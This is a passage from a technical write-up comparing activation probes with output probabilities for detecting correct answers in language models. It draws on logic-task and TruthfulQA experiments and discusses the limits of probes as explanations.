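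Qwen3-0.6B's answers to the logic questions are mainly miscalibrated, but the model also holds a small amount of information that its answer probabilities don't reflect, which accounts for the probe's advantage. To examine a case where the model lacks the information, the researchers described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether it ended at a given position. The model again always answered YES. On paths of four to six moves, the AUC was 0.54 for the margin and 0.58 for the probe. On paths of two or three moves, the AUC was 0.59 for the margin and somewhat higher for the probe, at 0.70.

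The evidence does not fully support the word "absent", because a linear probe at one token can miss information that sits at another token or that only a more complex classifier could extract. The table also omits a case from the same experiments. When Qwen3-4B had to answer with the letters A and B, its margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options, so it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round, as if the letters had swapped meanings. Changing the threshold cannot fix this, but reversing the margin's sign would, so the output did contain the information.

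The logic task has its own shortcuts. A probe given the model's activations for the conclusion without the premises had an AUC of 0.817, because invalid conclusions often sound less plausible. The AUC was 0.933 for invalid conclusions made by adding a negation. When the invalid conclusion swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. These cases are much better evidence that the model had computed whether the conclusion followed. The grid task has no such shortcut, because the wrong positions are correct answers for other paths.

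Villuri and colleagues also had models write conclusions, which is closer to how people use them. On this task, a classifier that used only ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, matched or beat the probes. With careful labels from two language-model judges, the classifier's AUC for the 4B model was 0.95 to 0.97, against 0.82 to 0.84 for the probes. The models often failed by writing fragments, so the failures were visible in the text. Keyword-based labels made the probes look better because those labels partly measured wording, which the activations also reflect.

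The paper concludes that most of what earlier researchers called hidden knowledge is already in the logits. Its experiments support this for synthetic logic problems in English and models of up to 8 billion parameters. A shifted threshold can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues in the same way, because adding a constant to the P(True) margin of every answer doesn't change which of two answers ranks higher, and so can't lower $K$.

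### Confident misconceptions

The gap is much wider on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, gave models these questions with right and wrong answers already filled in, and compared ways of telling them apart. The AUC was:

| Model | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
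| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

Elsewhere, the paper gives 0.48 instead of 0.64 for Qwen2-7B's P(True), but the probe scores far higher either way. On three ordinary sets of questions and claims, the same model's P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as a simple classifier on its activations. Cho and colleagues therefore claim that activations are better only for misconceptions that a model asserts confidently. In those cases, its output probabilities reflect what it tends to say, whether or not this is true.

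That explains why the output measures fail, but it doesn't establish what the probe detects. The probe was trained on labelled examples of popular myths, and the model may represent a statement as a popular myth without representing it as false. Cho and colleagues ruled out some simpler cues. Answer length alone gave an AUC of only 0.54, and the probe still worked on paraphrases of the answers, with an AUC of 0.93. But the paraphrased answers express the same myths, so this test can't show whether the probe detects falsehood or popular myths.

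The transfer results fit this suspicion. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUC between 0.39 and 0.66 on the three ordinary datasets. On HaluEval, another set of false answers, they scored 0.18 to 0.47, worse than guessing, although a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. Training jointly on several datasets raised the average on the ordinary datasets to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models. If a single direction represented truth, joint training should not have been necessary, but it may also have helped by reducing the probe's reliance on features specific to each dataset.

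Cho and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects what a model writes. They added it to Qwen2-7B's activations while the model answered TruthfulQA questions. The error rate was 56 per cent without the change, 52 per cent with the strongest push towards correctness and 61 per cent with the strongest push away from it. Adding random directions changed the error rate by less than one percentage point, which suggests that the direction itself has a modest influence. In a separate experiment, they removed the direction, and probes could no longer detect correct answers. This shows that detection depended on the direction, but does not establish that the model's answers did.

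### Why the results differ

| | Villuri and colleagues | Gekhman and colleagues | Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information needed | Premises in the prompt | Facts from training | Facts from training, against popular belief |
| Wrong answers | Valid conclusions with one edit | Written by the model | Supplied by the dataset |
| Labels | Known from how the task was built | A language model's judgement | The dataset's annotations |
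| Comparison | Across all prompts | Within each question | Across all questions |
| Probe's lead | Small, shrinking with size | Large for Gemma, smaller for Llama | Large, only on misconceptions |

The type of information probably matters most. When the premises are in the prompt, a capable model can work out the answer, and training favors passing the result on to the logits. With misconceptions, the wrong answer appears many times in the training text, so the most likely continuation differs from the true one. A probe trained on the right labels can then use information that is of little help in predicting text.

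Results also depend on whether answers are compared within a question or across questions. In the example with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 for right answers and 0.8 and 0.4 for wrong ones, suppose that 0.9 and 0.8 belong to one question and 0.5 and 0.4 to another. The right answer scores higher within each question, so $K$ is 1, but the AUC across both questions is 0.75. If a model tends to say "True" more readily on some subjects than on others, its output will look worse in a comparison across questions. This could explain some of the gap on TruthfulQA, but not the gap in *Inside-Out*, which compares only answers to the same question.

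A probe's advantage also depends on the output measure it is compared with. Token entropy doesn't indicate which option was right, so an AUC near 0.5 is unsurprising. The margin in the logic task is a stronger baseline because it directly compares the two possible verdicts. A fair test compares the probe with the best available output measure, using a threshold fitted on the same labelled examples as the probe, and with a classifier trained only on the text. The classifier is needed to tell whether the activations add any information beyond the text.

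### What a probe can add to an explanation

A probe adds information beyond the logits if it still does better after this comparison on kinds of questions it did not see in training. Even then, it may be wrong where the model was right. In the logic task, Qwen3-4B got 82 of the 1,200 conclusions wrong, and the probe was right about 52 of those (63 per cent) and wrong about the other 30. The probe's overall accuracy was 95.0 per cent, so it made about 60 errors in total. Replacing the model's answers with the probe's would therefore correct 52 errors and create about 30 new ones. This makes the probe more useful for choosing which answers to check than for replacing them.

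A probe misleads most easily when someone uses it to explain the model's answer. Suppose Qwen3-0.6B outputs YES for an invalid conclusion that the probe classifies as invalid. The model outputs YES for every prompt on this task, and the margin for this conclusion may well have been lower than for a valid one. If so, the information about validity reached the output but was too weak to overcome a shift that affected every prompt. A faithful explanation of the YES has to account for that shift, which a validity probe does not measure, so it would be wrong to infer from the probe that the model recognised the mistake and decided to output YES anyway.

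Agreement between the probe and the answer does not show that the model answered YES because it judged the conclusion valid. That explanation fits every valid prompt that the probe got right, but the model also answers YES on the invalid half of the prompts, which refutes it. To support such an explanation for a better model, a researcher has to change the activation along the probe's direction, by an amount that occurs between real prompts, and check that the margin moves enough to turn YES into NO.
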